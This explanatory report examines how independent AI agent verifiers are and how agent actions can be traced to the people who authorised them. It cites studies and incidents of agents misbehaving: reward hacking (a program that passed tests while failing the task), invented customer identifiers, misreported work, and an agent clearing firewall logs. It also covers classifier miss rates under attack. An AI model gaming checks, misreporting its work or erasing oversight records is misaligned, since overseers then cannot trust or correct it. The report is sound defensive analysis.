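Huang, Hsia and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-or-Stop*, made the kind of comparison that Nguyen and Tran's study lacks. They ran 1,800 trials of each method with injected problems and counted how often the software passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. This happened 31 times with a simple loop, 14 times when the loop had a reviewer, and twice when the work had to pass the review. This suggests that enforcing the review helps more than just having a reviewer. However, the problem was uncommon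 even with the simple loop (1.7% of trials), and the study used one family of models and 24 tasks.

A strict gate can also prevent good work from being finished. *LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 20 software repair tasks, each with a 30-minute limit. An ordinary coding agent solved 14 of 20, a worker with an independent reviewer solved 11 of 19, and the fully gated system solved 7 of 19. The researchers stopped the study early after seeing interim results and call it exploratory. The short time limit also puts any system with extra steps at a disadvantage.

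Still, none of the 19 gated runs reached formal completion, including the seven that had produced a correct repair. The same fault at the invoice company would leave paid invoices open.

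## When does a second agent, or a person, count as an independent check?

Huang and colleagues found that enforcing a review prevented hidden faults, but they used only one family of models. A reviewer from the same family as the worker may miss the same faults, in which case its approval adds little. The important measure is how likely the reviewer is to accept a wrong proposal.

### The cost of a shared blind spot

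Suppose the invoice company's preparer drafts 1,000 payments, of which 100 are wrong. The verifier refuses 5% of the 900 correct drafts, so it accepts 855. If it misses 20% of the wrong drafts, 20 of the 875 accepted drafts are wrong, or 2.3%. A verifier that shares the preparer's blind spots might miss 60%, so that 60 of 915 accepted drafts are wrong, or 6.6%.

In general, let w be the share of proposals that are wrong, m the share of wrong proposals that the verifier misses, and r the share of correct proposals that it refuses. Then

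share of accepted proposals that are wrong = wm / (wm + (1 − w)(1 − r)).

The worse verifier can look like the better one because it refuses 85 drafts instead of 125, and a manager could take the lower number as a sign that the preparer is doing well. For comparison, a verifier that refused 5% of all drafts at random would leave the share of errors unchanged at 10%.

The company has to measure m on the preparer's own mistakes. A verifier might catch most of the errors testers plant and still accept the preparer's, because both models are prone to the same misreading of an invoice. Here, a verifier is independent of a proposer if it is no more likely to accept that proposer's errors than anyone else's.

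The same question arises when the company adds a second verifier. If each misses 20% of wrong drafts and their misses are unrelated, 4 of the 100 wrong drafts get past both. If both miss the same drafts, 20 get through, as many as with the first verifier alone.

### Different models, same mistakes

A verifier from another company may not be an independent check, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The study attributes this to shared errors. Some of the gap could also come from weaker models outvoting a stronger one,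 which would happen even if their errors were unrelated.

A common origin explains only part of the overlap in models' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of them, which is unsurprising because one appears to be built on the other. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87%. More accurate models also tended to agree more in their errors, so a company that upgrades both its preparer and its verifier may get fewer errors overall, but the verifier may miss a larger share of them.

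*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on people. If n equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by

(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

Averaging the forecasts of three models, whose errors have a correlation of 0.77, removes about 15% of the variance of a single model's error. Averaging three people's forecasts, at a correlation of 0.2, would remove about 53%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the figures for people come from different questions. Even forecasters who reason separately will err in the same direction when something surprising happens.

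A company could measure the overlap in errors between its own two models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has each model answer a question several times and pairs every answer from one with every answer from the other. Among the pairings with at least one wrong answer, it calculates the share in which both are wrong in the same way. If the preparer's model misreads an invoice in three of five runs and the verifier's model in two of five, always giving the same false account number, then 6 of the 25 pairings contain two correct answers and 6 contain the same error twice, so the overlap is 6/19, or 32%. The study compares this share with the overlap one would expect from the two models' error rates and from how often other models agree on a wrong answer. The comparison with other models matters because on some questions nearly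 every model gives the same wrong answer.

These studies had models answer questions, not check somebody else's answers. Spotting a mistake in a draft may be easier than avoiding it, so the overlap is a reason to suspect that m is high, but it doesn't measure m.

### Leniency towards familiar work

A model may also favour work that resembles its own. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) list self-preference among the known weaknesses of models that score the record of an agent's work. They cite Arjun Panickssery and colleagues (2024), who found that models recognise and favour their own output, and Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025), who argue that similarity between models undermines AI oversight.

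Unlike a blind spot for one kind of error, general leniency also makes the verifier refuse fewer correct drafts. Suppose leniency raised m, the share of wrong drafts accepted, from 20% to 30% and cut r, the share of correct drafts refused, from 5% to 2%. The share of accepted drafts that are wrong would rise from 2.3% to 3.3%, but more of the honest suppliers would be paid on time. The company would probably notice the faster payments before it noticed the extra errors.

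### One model as planner, actor and verifier

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested the least independent arrangement, in which the agent and its verifier are the same model. The tests used simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, taken from the τ-bench benchmark, and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. The paper compared three designs. In the simplest, the model calls tools directly. In the other two, the model plans, proposes a tool call and verifies it before it runs, with different instructions for each role. The stricter of these two adds the business's procedural rules to the verifier's instructions. Each model ran 165 tasks three times in each design, for a total of 2,970 runs.

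The table compares the simplest design with the strictest. In this comparison, a success counts as safe only if the agent broke no rules along the way. Changing a booking before confirming the customer's identity, for example, would break a rule.

| Model and setting | Safe successes, without → with verifier | Unsafe successes, without → with verifier | Text processed with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
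| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% → 0.0% | 22.7% → 23.3% | 2.8 times as much |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0% → 0.6% | 21.2% → 20.9% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% → 4.7% | 28.0% → 20.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6% → 2.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% | 2.0 times |

The verifier at least doubled the text that the models had to process and changed almost nothing in three of the four settings. With GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, unsafe successes fell and safe ones rose, while overall success dropped from 28.7% to 25.3%. This suggests a trade-off between safety and success, but results varied enough between runs that the changes could be due to chance.

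The paper also reports that the verifier intercepted 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's rule-breaking proposals in the shop, which is hard to reconcile with the table. Part of the explanation is that this is a percentage of proposals. If the verifier refuses an agent twice and lets the third attempt through, that counts as two interceptions and one violation.

The verifier's instructions probably explain more. The most common violation in the shop was using made-up identifiers. In one run without a verifier, a customer hesitated to give any details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted this as identification. The verifier's instructions, printed in the paper, tell it to approve any tool that searches for customer data, so a verifier that followed them would have approved the search for John Doe. Sah and colleagues propose that fixed code should check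 whether each identifier in a call came from an earlier result, but they haven't tested this.

They also conclude that agents rarely recover after a refusal, since nearly 85% of interventions did not lead to a safe alternative. But their breakdown suggests that most of these agents would have failed anyway. Runs with neither refusals nor tool errors succeeded only 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for runs with refusals alone. Tool errors did more damage, and runs with both problems succeeded only 7.7% of the time.

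When an agent failed three checks in one turn, the runtime executed its last proposal anyway, so the system failed open. This happened in only 28 runs, and counting them as failures hardly changes the results.

The paper's subtitle calls the trade-off "horizon dependent", but the researchers varied the number of turns an agent could take, not the length of the tasks. With GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks, the verifier cut success within five turns from 16.0% to 9.3%. Within fifteen turns, success was almost the same, at 22.7% without the verifier and 22.0% with it. A short limit therefore makes verification look more harmful than it is. Longer limits did not make the agents safer, though. When the researchers raised the limit in steps from 10 turns to 80 in a separate series of shop tasks, success stopped improving at 30 turns and safe success stayed near zero throughout.

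The study can't show whether another model would have been a better verifier, because one model played every role. Both models are far smaller than the leading ones, which may recover from refusals more often.

### Models gather the evidence and code gives the verdict

Sun and colleagues also used one model for every role in their five-step system, but no role can issue a verdict.

1. One role turns the agent's record into separate claims, before any check has run.
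2. Another works out what the task requires. It sees the task and the starting conditions but not the agent's account, so the agent can't replace the task with an easier one.
3. A critic looks for a case that would meet every requirement and still fail the task, or fail a requirement and still be correct.
4. Three further roles propose a check for each requirement, run it and review the evidence.
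5. Fixed code combines the results into a verdict.

The code distinguishes evidence from the *record*, meaning what the agent's tool calls reported, from evidence from the *world*, meaning the files or other results that the agent delivered. The verdicts would apply to a payment roughly like this:

| Verdict | Condition | At the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Every requirement holds on conclusive evidence, at least some of it from the world | The bank's own data show one payment of €4,800 to the right account |
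| Supported | Every requirement holds, but some of the evidence is limited | The bank shows the payment, and the match with the invoice rests on reading a poor scan |
| Partial | Every check that could run passed, but at least one could not run | The bank shows the payment, but the ledger is offline |
| Unverified | A check crashed, or all the evidence comes from the record | Only the executor's log shows a payment |
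| Refuted | Conclusive evidence shows that the result breaks a mandatory requirement | The money went to another account |

Sun and colleagues tested the system by having it choose the best of five recorded attempts at each of 89 computer tasks from Terminal-Bench. The choice mattered on 36 tasks, where some attempts had passed the benchmark's tests and others had failed. The system picked a passing attempt on 30 of them. When the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, only scored the records, it picked a passing attempt on 24.

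That comparison makes the new system look slightly better than it is, because a tie for first place counted as a success if any of the tied attempts had passed, and a system with five verdicts will produce more ties than one with fine-grained scores. A scoring method using a different model had also reached about 28 of 36 on the same attempts.

The six failures show where the evidence still depended on the agent. In two of them, the system verified a failed attempt because its checks relied on data the agent had left behind. The same kind of error occurred in a task that asked for the fifth most similar document in a collection. The agent ranked the documents wrongly, and the verifier used that ranking as proof that the answer was right. A stronger model in the verifier roles avoided this mistake. But both models accepted a database recovery after checking it against the database the agent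 had repaired, an example of what Bhardwaj and colleagues call self-attestation.

Two other failures came from reading a requirement too literally and rejecting the only correct attempt. In the last two, the sandbox couldn't run the decisive checks.

By gathering fresh evidence, the verifier also found an error that the benchmark's tests had missed. One task was to write a fast program that calculates a property of small matrices. An agent's program passed the tests, but the verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found one for which the result broke the condition stated in the task. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent satisfied the test instead of the task. The agent delivered the program even though its own stress test had shown a failure of this kind.

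In another experiment, Luna served as both the agent and the verifier. The agent received the verifier's objections while it was still working, and it solved more tasks on all three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Agent alone | Agent with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, public sample | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym, selected tasks | 50 | 37 | 45 |

A verifier can help even when it is the same model as the agent, provided it has to run checks instead of giving an opinion. Some of the gain may come from extra work, because the runs with a verifier took about ten times as long and the researchers did not give the lone agent equal computing time. They also ran each task only once per condition.

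The system doesn't fully separate its own roles, either. In these experiments, only written instructions specified which tools each role could use, although a sandbox confined the roles that handled evidence.

### Five ways to make a check more independent

| Change | What it helps to prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Use another model family | Errors peculiar to one model | Both models find the same false invoice convincing |
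| Give the verifier different information | The proposer's explanation swaying the verifier | The verifier lacks a fact that it needs |
| Use deterministic tests | Persuasion, and verdicts that vary between runs | An error that nobody wrote a test for |
| Obtain fresh evidence | Acceptance of the proposer's false record | The outside source is wrong as well |
| Remove the power to edit | The verifier's own unchecked changes | The verifier accepts the wrong draft as it stands |

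Changing the model family is the easiest of these, but the studies of shared errors suggest that it does little on its own. Two models that read the same forged invoice both see the thief's account number. A program that compares the number with the ledger would catch the forgery, and a phone call to the supplier would catch it even if the thief had altered the ledger. Making the verifier read-only, as Nguyen and Tran do, keeps an error visible but doesn't make the verifier more likely to notice it. Verifiers of every kind can also be misled, which is another reason to limit what the proposer can tell them.

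### People who approve almost everything

The formula also applies to an employee who clicks "approve". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a careful person will approve about 97% of requests if 97% are harmless. To judge how careful people are, one has to know how they respond to dangerous requests. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

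If someone this inattentive checked the company's 1,000 drafts and rejected 3% of the correct ones, 9.0% of the accepted drafts would be wrong, compared with 10% if nobody checked them.

Anthropic gave the same 1,053 commands to *auto mode*, in which a language model decides in the person's place. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The two checks were not independent, because the testers were especially poor at catching the commands that auto mode missed. They caught 6 of those 116, about 5%, compared with 13.6% of all commands. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone.

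Anthropic ran this study on its own product. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and they worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Developers might guard their own code more carefully, although Anthropic's usage data show that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose the mode themselves and a model graded the harm.

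People object more often when they are asked about larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may often have rejected a plan because they wanted something different, not because it was dangerous. Still, the invoice company would do better to show an employee one daily list of new suppliers and unusual amounts than to interrupt her for every payment. She should also see the invoice and the ledger entry, so that she doesn't have to rely on the preparer's summary.

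### What auto mode's classifier sees

Auto mode's verifier is a *classifier*, here a model that sorts actions into "allow" and "block". When Anthropic described the design, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so one Claude model was checking another. Anthropic instead sought independence by restricting the information the classifier receives. It gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach it.

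Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs. When the classifier was also given the explanations and tool results, it did worse on a set of actions that went beyond an agent's instructions. When given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. The chosen design also has a drawback, because the classifier can't tell whether an agent trying to cancel "job abc123" found that name in a search or made it up. Made-up identifiers were the most common violation in Sah and colleagues' shop.

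The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter, instructed to block uncertain cases, checks each action. Only the actions it flags get a slower review.

| Version | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Artificial data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes almost all the false alarms but lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as approval. For example, asking an agent to "clean up" a proposed change does not authorise it to overwrite the project's history, and asking it to "sort things out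 with the packaging supplier" does not authorise a payment.

Tests by outsiders give very different miss rates. The safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier, and Anthropic then strengthened it. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all attacks, old and new, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. By contrast, Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test with 128 deliberately ambiguous situations, in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions. Many of the missed actions were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. A company therefore has to include the actions that never reach a verifier when it calculates m.

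If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code hands the decision to a person. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

### When agents approve one another

Suppose the invoice company adds a second preparer agent and lets each of the two approve the other's drafts. This satisfies a simple rule against self-approval. But if both agents run on the same model with the same instructions, one forged invoice can deceive both, so the second approval isn't an independent check. A hijacked preparer could also ask the other to approve a draft in a message that looks routine.

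An agent that can create other agents can more easily get its own proposals approved without an independent check. L3M prevents an agent from granting a permission it doesn't hold, but a coordinator that holds the rights to draft and to approve could give one right to each of two child agents. The log would show separate parties, even though the coordinator instructed both. To prevent this, a runtime has to check who created and instructed the approver, as well as whether the approver and proposer have different names.

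Anthropic addressed a related problem in Claude Code's auto mode. When the main agent delegates a task to a subagent, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the task would look user-authorised to a classifier that checked only the subagent. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier at delegation, when the task can still be identified as coming from the main agent, and the classifier can block the handoff. A further check when the subagent returns its results can only add a warning.

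GitHub, a site for sharing code, in effect treats an agent and the person who gave it a task as one party. Its coding agent, Copilot, can write a *pull request*, a proposed change that others review before it joins the shared code. Many projects require a certain number of approvals first. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a user's approval of a Copilot pull request doesn't count towards that number, and another reviewer must approve. In an earlier version, GitHub specified that the rule applied to the person who had asked Copilot for the change. Under the same rule, the employee at the invoice company who typed "Pay the invoice from the packaging supplier" would not be allowed to approve the payment.

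Two changes in 2026 complicate this. In August, GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot's automatic code review would fully examine pull requests written by Copilot's own agent. A few days later, it announced that the reviewer's approval could count towards the required number of approvals (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). This option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to particular files. Like a human reviewer's approval, Copilot's lapses if the code changes afterwards.

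The announcement doesn't address whether Copilot's approval can count for code that Copilot wrote. If it can, a project that requires one approval could accept a change that one Copilot product wrote and another approved, with no person involved except the requester. A project that requires two approvals would still need one from another person, if Copilot can supply only one.

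## Can an agent's action be traced to the person who authorised it?

GitHub can discount a requester's approval of a Copilot change only because it knows who made the request. The invoice company also needs to know who requested a payment, and if the payment goes to the wrong place, it needs a record of everything that happened between the request and the transfer.

### Six questions for an audit trail

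Suppose the employee who typed "Pay the invoice from the packaging supplier" is called Marta. A complete audit trail for her payment would contain the answers to six questions.

| Question | What to record | The packaging payment |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | The person, their exact words and the time | Marta, at 13:55 |
| Who proposed the action? | The agent, its model and instructions, and whoever created it | The preparer, working on Marta's request |
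| Under which rules? | The policy version, the verdict and the facts behind it | Version 12, "allow", nothing else paid that day |
| Who approved it? | The approver, and a fingerprint of what they approved | The verifier, at 14:02:00 |
| What ran? | The exact call and the credential behind it | The executor's payment request, at 14:02:01 |
| What changed? | The result, taken from the system where it happened | €4,800 left the company's bank account |

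The policy version is easy to leave out of the record. If the finance department lowers its limit per payment to €4,000 next week, an investigator who sees only the current rules will think the gate wrongly allowed an earlier payment above that amount.

The company also has to be able to link the records. The gate, the agents and the bank may each keep a separate log, so the runtime should give every task a reference number and attach it to each record. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies describe a scenario in which several agents collaborate to approve payments or update records, and the outcome is wrong. Because each agent made only part of the decision and the logs are fragmented, it is hard to tell which component or design choice caused the error.

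### One disputed payment, with and without the chain

A month later, the packaging supplier complains that it never received its money. With complete records, an investigator can start at the bank and work backwards.

1. The bank statement shows €4,800 going to an account ending 77, but the supplier's real account ends 31.
2. The executor's receipt has the same payment reference, so the payment did pass through the gate.
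3. The fingerprint in the verifier's approval matches the payment, so nobody changed the account number after approval.
4. The preparer copied the number from the ledger at 13:58.
5. The ledger's history shows that someone using the login of Tom, another employee, replaced 31 with 77 three weeks earlier.
6. The delegation chain leads from the preparer back to Marta, who asked the company's agents to pay the supplier and never mentioned an account.

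The agents passed on an error that was already in the ledger, and the investigator now has one login and one date to examine. The records don't prove that Tom made the change, because someone could have stolen his password.

Now suppose that all four agents and everyone in accounts share a single login, "accounts", for both the bank and the ledger. The ledger's history shows only that "accounts" changed the number. Tom, Marta, a hijacked preparer or a thief could have done it. The runtime's log may still show that the executor sent the payment, but it can't show who changed the ledger from outside the runtime. The investigator can compare the time of the change with staff rotas and agent tasks, but if two people and three agents were working at that moment, the result is a guess. The company also can't lock out one suspect without changing the login for everyone.

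A shared login can also hide the problem, because the log looks legitimate, as it did in the agencies' procurement scenario. Missing entries, such as those lost from Jing's log, break the link between an action and the person who authorised it.

### Whose name goes on the action?

A company can give an agent an employee's login, an identity of its own, or a credential that names both the agent and the person.

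| Arrangement | Name in the bank's log | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses Marta's login | Marta | Whether Marta or the agent acted |
| The agent has its own identity | The executor | Whom it was acting for |
| The credential names both | The executor, for Marta | Whether Marta wanted this particular payment |

The quickest way to get an agent working is to let it use a person's login. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo describe it as already common for people to give agents their personal and work credentials. They also discuss agents that run on an employee's computer under the employee's account, which have broad access and can impersonate the employee. They warn that this undermines *non-repudiation*, the ability to prove who did something so that the person can't credibly deny it. If the payment was made with Marta's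 login, she can say that her agent made it without her knowledge, and nobody can disprove that from the log.

Like the six agencies, Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identity. They also want that identity bound to the person or system operating the agent. They think existing standards can support much of this inside a company. This is harder when members of the public send agents to a shop or a bank, because the business doesn't control those agents and may be unable to tell an agent from its user.

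A separate identity helps only if nobody else can use it. Many agents authenticate with an API key or a *bearer token*, a credential that works for whoever holds it. A log entry made with a bearer token shows only that somebody had the token, not who used it. Fisher and Galluzzo therefore recommend short-lived, narrowly limited credentials, and point to methods that also require the sender to prove possession of a secret key.

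*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) turns similar advice into detailed requirements. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft requires each agent to have exactly one identifier, which must stay the same for as long as that identity exists. Credentials must expire, and the language model must never see them, because an injected instruction could make it reveal them. When an agent acts for a user, the system should preserve the user's details, consider them when authorising actions and record them in the audit trail. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft as a basis for further work, but it is not yet a standard.

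People must also be able to look up the identifier after the agent has shut down. Even if a preparer runs for only two minutes, the company should keep the preparer's registry entry for as long as it keeps the logs.

### How OAuth carries authority from one agent to the next

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program act for someone without knowing that person's password. An *authorization server* issues the program a token, which the program presents when it makes a request. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, note that the Model Context Protocol uses OAuth as its main way of authorising agents.

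When one agent hands work to another, the second can exchange a token for a new one. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define this process for both impersonation and delegation. With impersonation, the new token names Marta alone, as if the agent had borrowed her login. With delegation, it names her and the agent acting for her. A field called "act" holds the current agent and can contain earlier ones inside it. If the preparer passes a payment to the executor, the token might contain:

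- **Subject:** Marta
- **Current actor:** the executor
- **Earlier actor:** the preparer

*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three things that this seemingly complete chain leaves out.

The first is the limits set at each step. Marta may have authorised one payment of €4,800, while the preparer asked the server for permission to pay any supplier. The bank sees only the final permission, so it can't tell whether an agent along the way narrowed or widened it.

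The list of actors also comes only from the authorization server. The preparer doesn't sign the delegation, so there is no independent evidence that it delegated anything. OAuth's existing delegation methods don't define a way to pause and ask Marta whether she accepts a new agent joining the task.

Liu and colleagues propose adding a second record to the token, with an entry for every handoff. Each entry records who delegated to whom and when, and can include the limits that applied and a short description of the operation. The server signs the entry, and the delegating agent can sign it too, so that neither could invent or deny the handoff alone. As in L3M, no handoff may widen the permission. The server can also stop and ask the user, for example when an agent delegates to a new partner or the operation is risky.

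In the invoice example, the bank could then trace the executor's token back to Marta's request and check that the payment stayed within that request at every step. However, the agent's signature is optional, and without it the record again depends entirely on the server. Even a genuine signature shows only that someone used the agent's key, so a preparer that had followed instructions in a malicious invoice would still produce a valid one.

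The proposal also covers only linear chains, and Liu and colleagues leave cases where several paths meet at one agent for later. Separation of duties tends to create such cases, because the executor acts on both the preparer's draft and the verifier's approval. The company itself would have to record the approval separately and link it to the chain.

### Where the person drops out

The chain can lose its link to Marta even when every agent has its own identity. One weak point is the token exchange. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the current standard treats earlier actors as information only and doesn't define how to preserve the path over several exchanges. A service in the middle could drop the preparer's name and still issue a valid token.

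Prasad and colleagues propose six ways to carry the path, some of which reveal only part of it. A company might want to hide part of the path because outsiders could use the full version to see which employees and agents it uses. The supplier's bank probably doesn't need to know Marta's name, but the company does, so somebody must keep a complete copy that an investigator can match to the shortened one.

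The record of who authorised an action can also be lost when the token format changes. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that different kinds of OAuth token have no consistent way to represent delegated actors. According to an earlier version, IETF's *OAuth Actor Profile* (2026), companies therefore invent their own conventions, and the service receiving a request can't reliably determine who authorised it. If the invoice company writes Marta's name in a field that the bank's software doesn't read, the bank receives her name but doesn't use it.

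Some tasks are not started by a person. For example, a company might schedule an agent to pay every approved invoice on Friday morning. IETF's *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026) normally names the principal in a token's subject field, but if the agent is operating independently, the field names the agent itself. A later version of the draft, by Raut (2026), replaces the token each time one agent hands over to another and updates the information about the chain. This preserves the sequence of agents, but it can't identify a person whom nobody recorded at the start. The company should treat the schedule as a grant of permission, and record who created it, what limits it has and when it expires.

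All of these documents are working drafts that expire after six months unless renewed or replaced. Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, claims that no standard yet defines a tamper-proof audit trail that works across systems and records which agent used whose credential, for what, and through which chain. Sweeney has reason to stress this gap because he or she is proposing a remedy, but the other drafts describe similar omissions. The IETF draft also reports that the OAuth working group made agents acting for users an explicit part of its remit in June 2026, and that several dozen individual drafts address some part of the problem.

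### Keeping the log away from the agents

In one scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners, an agent has broad permission to change files so that it can install software updates. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The same could happen at the invoice company if an agent could edit the records of its own payments.

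The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it. In practice, the runtime should write the log from the calls it handles, without relying on each agent to report them. The agencies also want companies to compare agents' reports with system logs through several independent monitoring systems.

They recommend a single log of all exchanges between agents, a record of each chain of grants, and readable records of which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. Those last records would have shown where the preparer found the false account number. But an agent's tools may act outside the part of the system that the company monitors, so a log of requests can miss some of their effects.

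The agencies warn that recording all of an agent's long reasoning and large inputs produces huge logs, much of which is repetitive or irrelevant to oversight. They recommend logs that are both comprehensive and storage-efficient, but don't say exactly what a company may leave out. Based on the six questions, the invoice company could keep a short record of every payment indefinitely, and the full text that each model read for a shorter period. The short record would include a fingerprint of the full text to show whether anyone has altered it.

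### NIST is still asking the questions

Booth and colleagues sought advice on a possible project in a February 2026 draft paper for the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds and documents example security systems. Their questions include how to bind an agent's actions to human authorisation, how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and verifiable, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do.

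The proposed project would cover agents inside organisations, where a company controls both the agents and the systems they access. It would initially leave out external agents from untrusted sources, so it wouldn't settle how the invoice company should identify the supplier's agent.

The questions drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The NCCoE has since released a summary of the responses and now accepts comments continuously. Responses to a separate NIST request on agent security expressed similar views. *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026), which summarises those filings, reports broad agreement that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

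In their August post, Fisher and Galluzzo warn that approvals given out of habit no longer provide the accountability they were meant to. The log would still list Marta as the approver, so it should also record what the screen showed her and how long she took to decide. If she approved the fiftieth request in one second, her approval is poor evidence that she understood it.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

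Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. Article 26 requires the organisation using such a system to keep the logs it controls for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

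A system is high-risk mainly if it has one of the uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants or judging a person's creditworthiness, or is a safety component of certain regulated products. Paying suppliers is not a listed use, so these duties wouldn't apply to the invoice agents just because they handle money.

The duties don't apply yet either. They were due to apply to the listed uses in August 2026, but amendments delaying them entered into force on 27 July (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products.

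Even then, Article 12 won't generally require a log to name the person who authorised an action. It does require logs for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, to identify the people who verified the result. A company could therefore comply with Article 12 and still be unable to trace a payment to Marta. Some fraud may also surface only after the six-month minimum for keeping logs has passed.

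### Does every agent have an owner?

Tracing an action to an agent is of little use unless someone at the company is accountable for that agent. The six agencies tell organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies, and to regularly compare their registry of agents with the agents actually running. Neither the agencies nor NIST reports how many organisations can name an owner for each agent.

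A survey would be weak evidence on this question because managers can't count agents they don't know about. Fisher and Galluzzo note that agents installed on employees' own computers are especially hard to bring into a central registry. A survey by a company that sells agent identity products warrants more caution, since a worrying result helps its sales. Companies with the same commercial interest also took part in the consultations. According to the Technology Policy Institute, Okta, which sells identity software, was among the companies that called for agents to have their own verifiable identities.

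An audit would give better evidence than a manager's report. Suppose an auditor searches a company's systems and finds 200 agents that are running or hold a valid credential. The registry lists 150 of them, each with a named owner, but the owners of 30 have left the company. A manager who consulted the registry could truthfully report that every registered agent has a named owner. The auditor would find a current owner for only 120 of the 200 agents, or 60%.

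### What the log can't explain

In the disputed payment, the preparer copied a false account number from the ledger, so the log was enough to explain its draft. Suppose instead that the ledger had the correct number and the preparer still wrote the account ending 77. The log would show the invoice, the ledger entry and the draft, but not whether the model had followed an instruction planted in the invoice, misread a digit or made the number up.

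The investigator could ask the preparer why it chose that account, but the answer would be more model output. Smyth and colleagues' tests showed that an agent can misreport even simple facts about its work, such as whether it opened every file. Its stated reasons are harder to check, and they may fit every event in the log without being what caused the choice. Booth and colleagues ask how agents could log both their actions and their "intent" in a tamper-proof way. Such a log would show that nobody had altered the agent's statement, but the statement could have been wrong when it was recorded.

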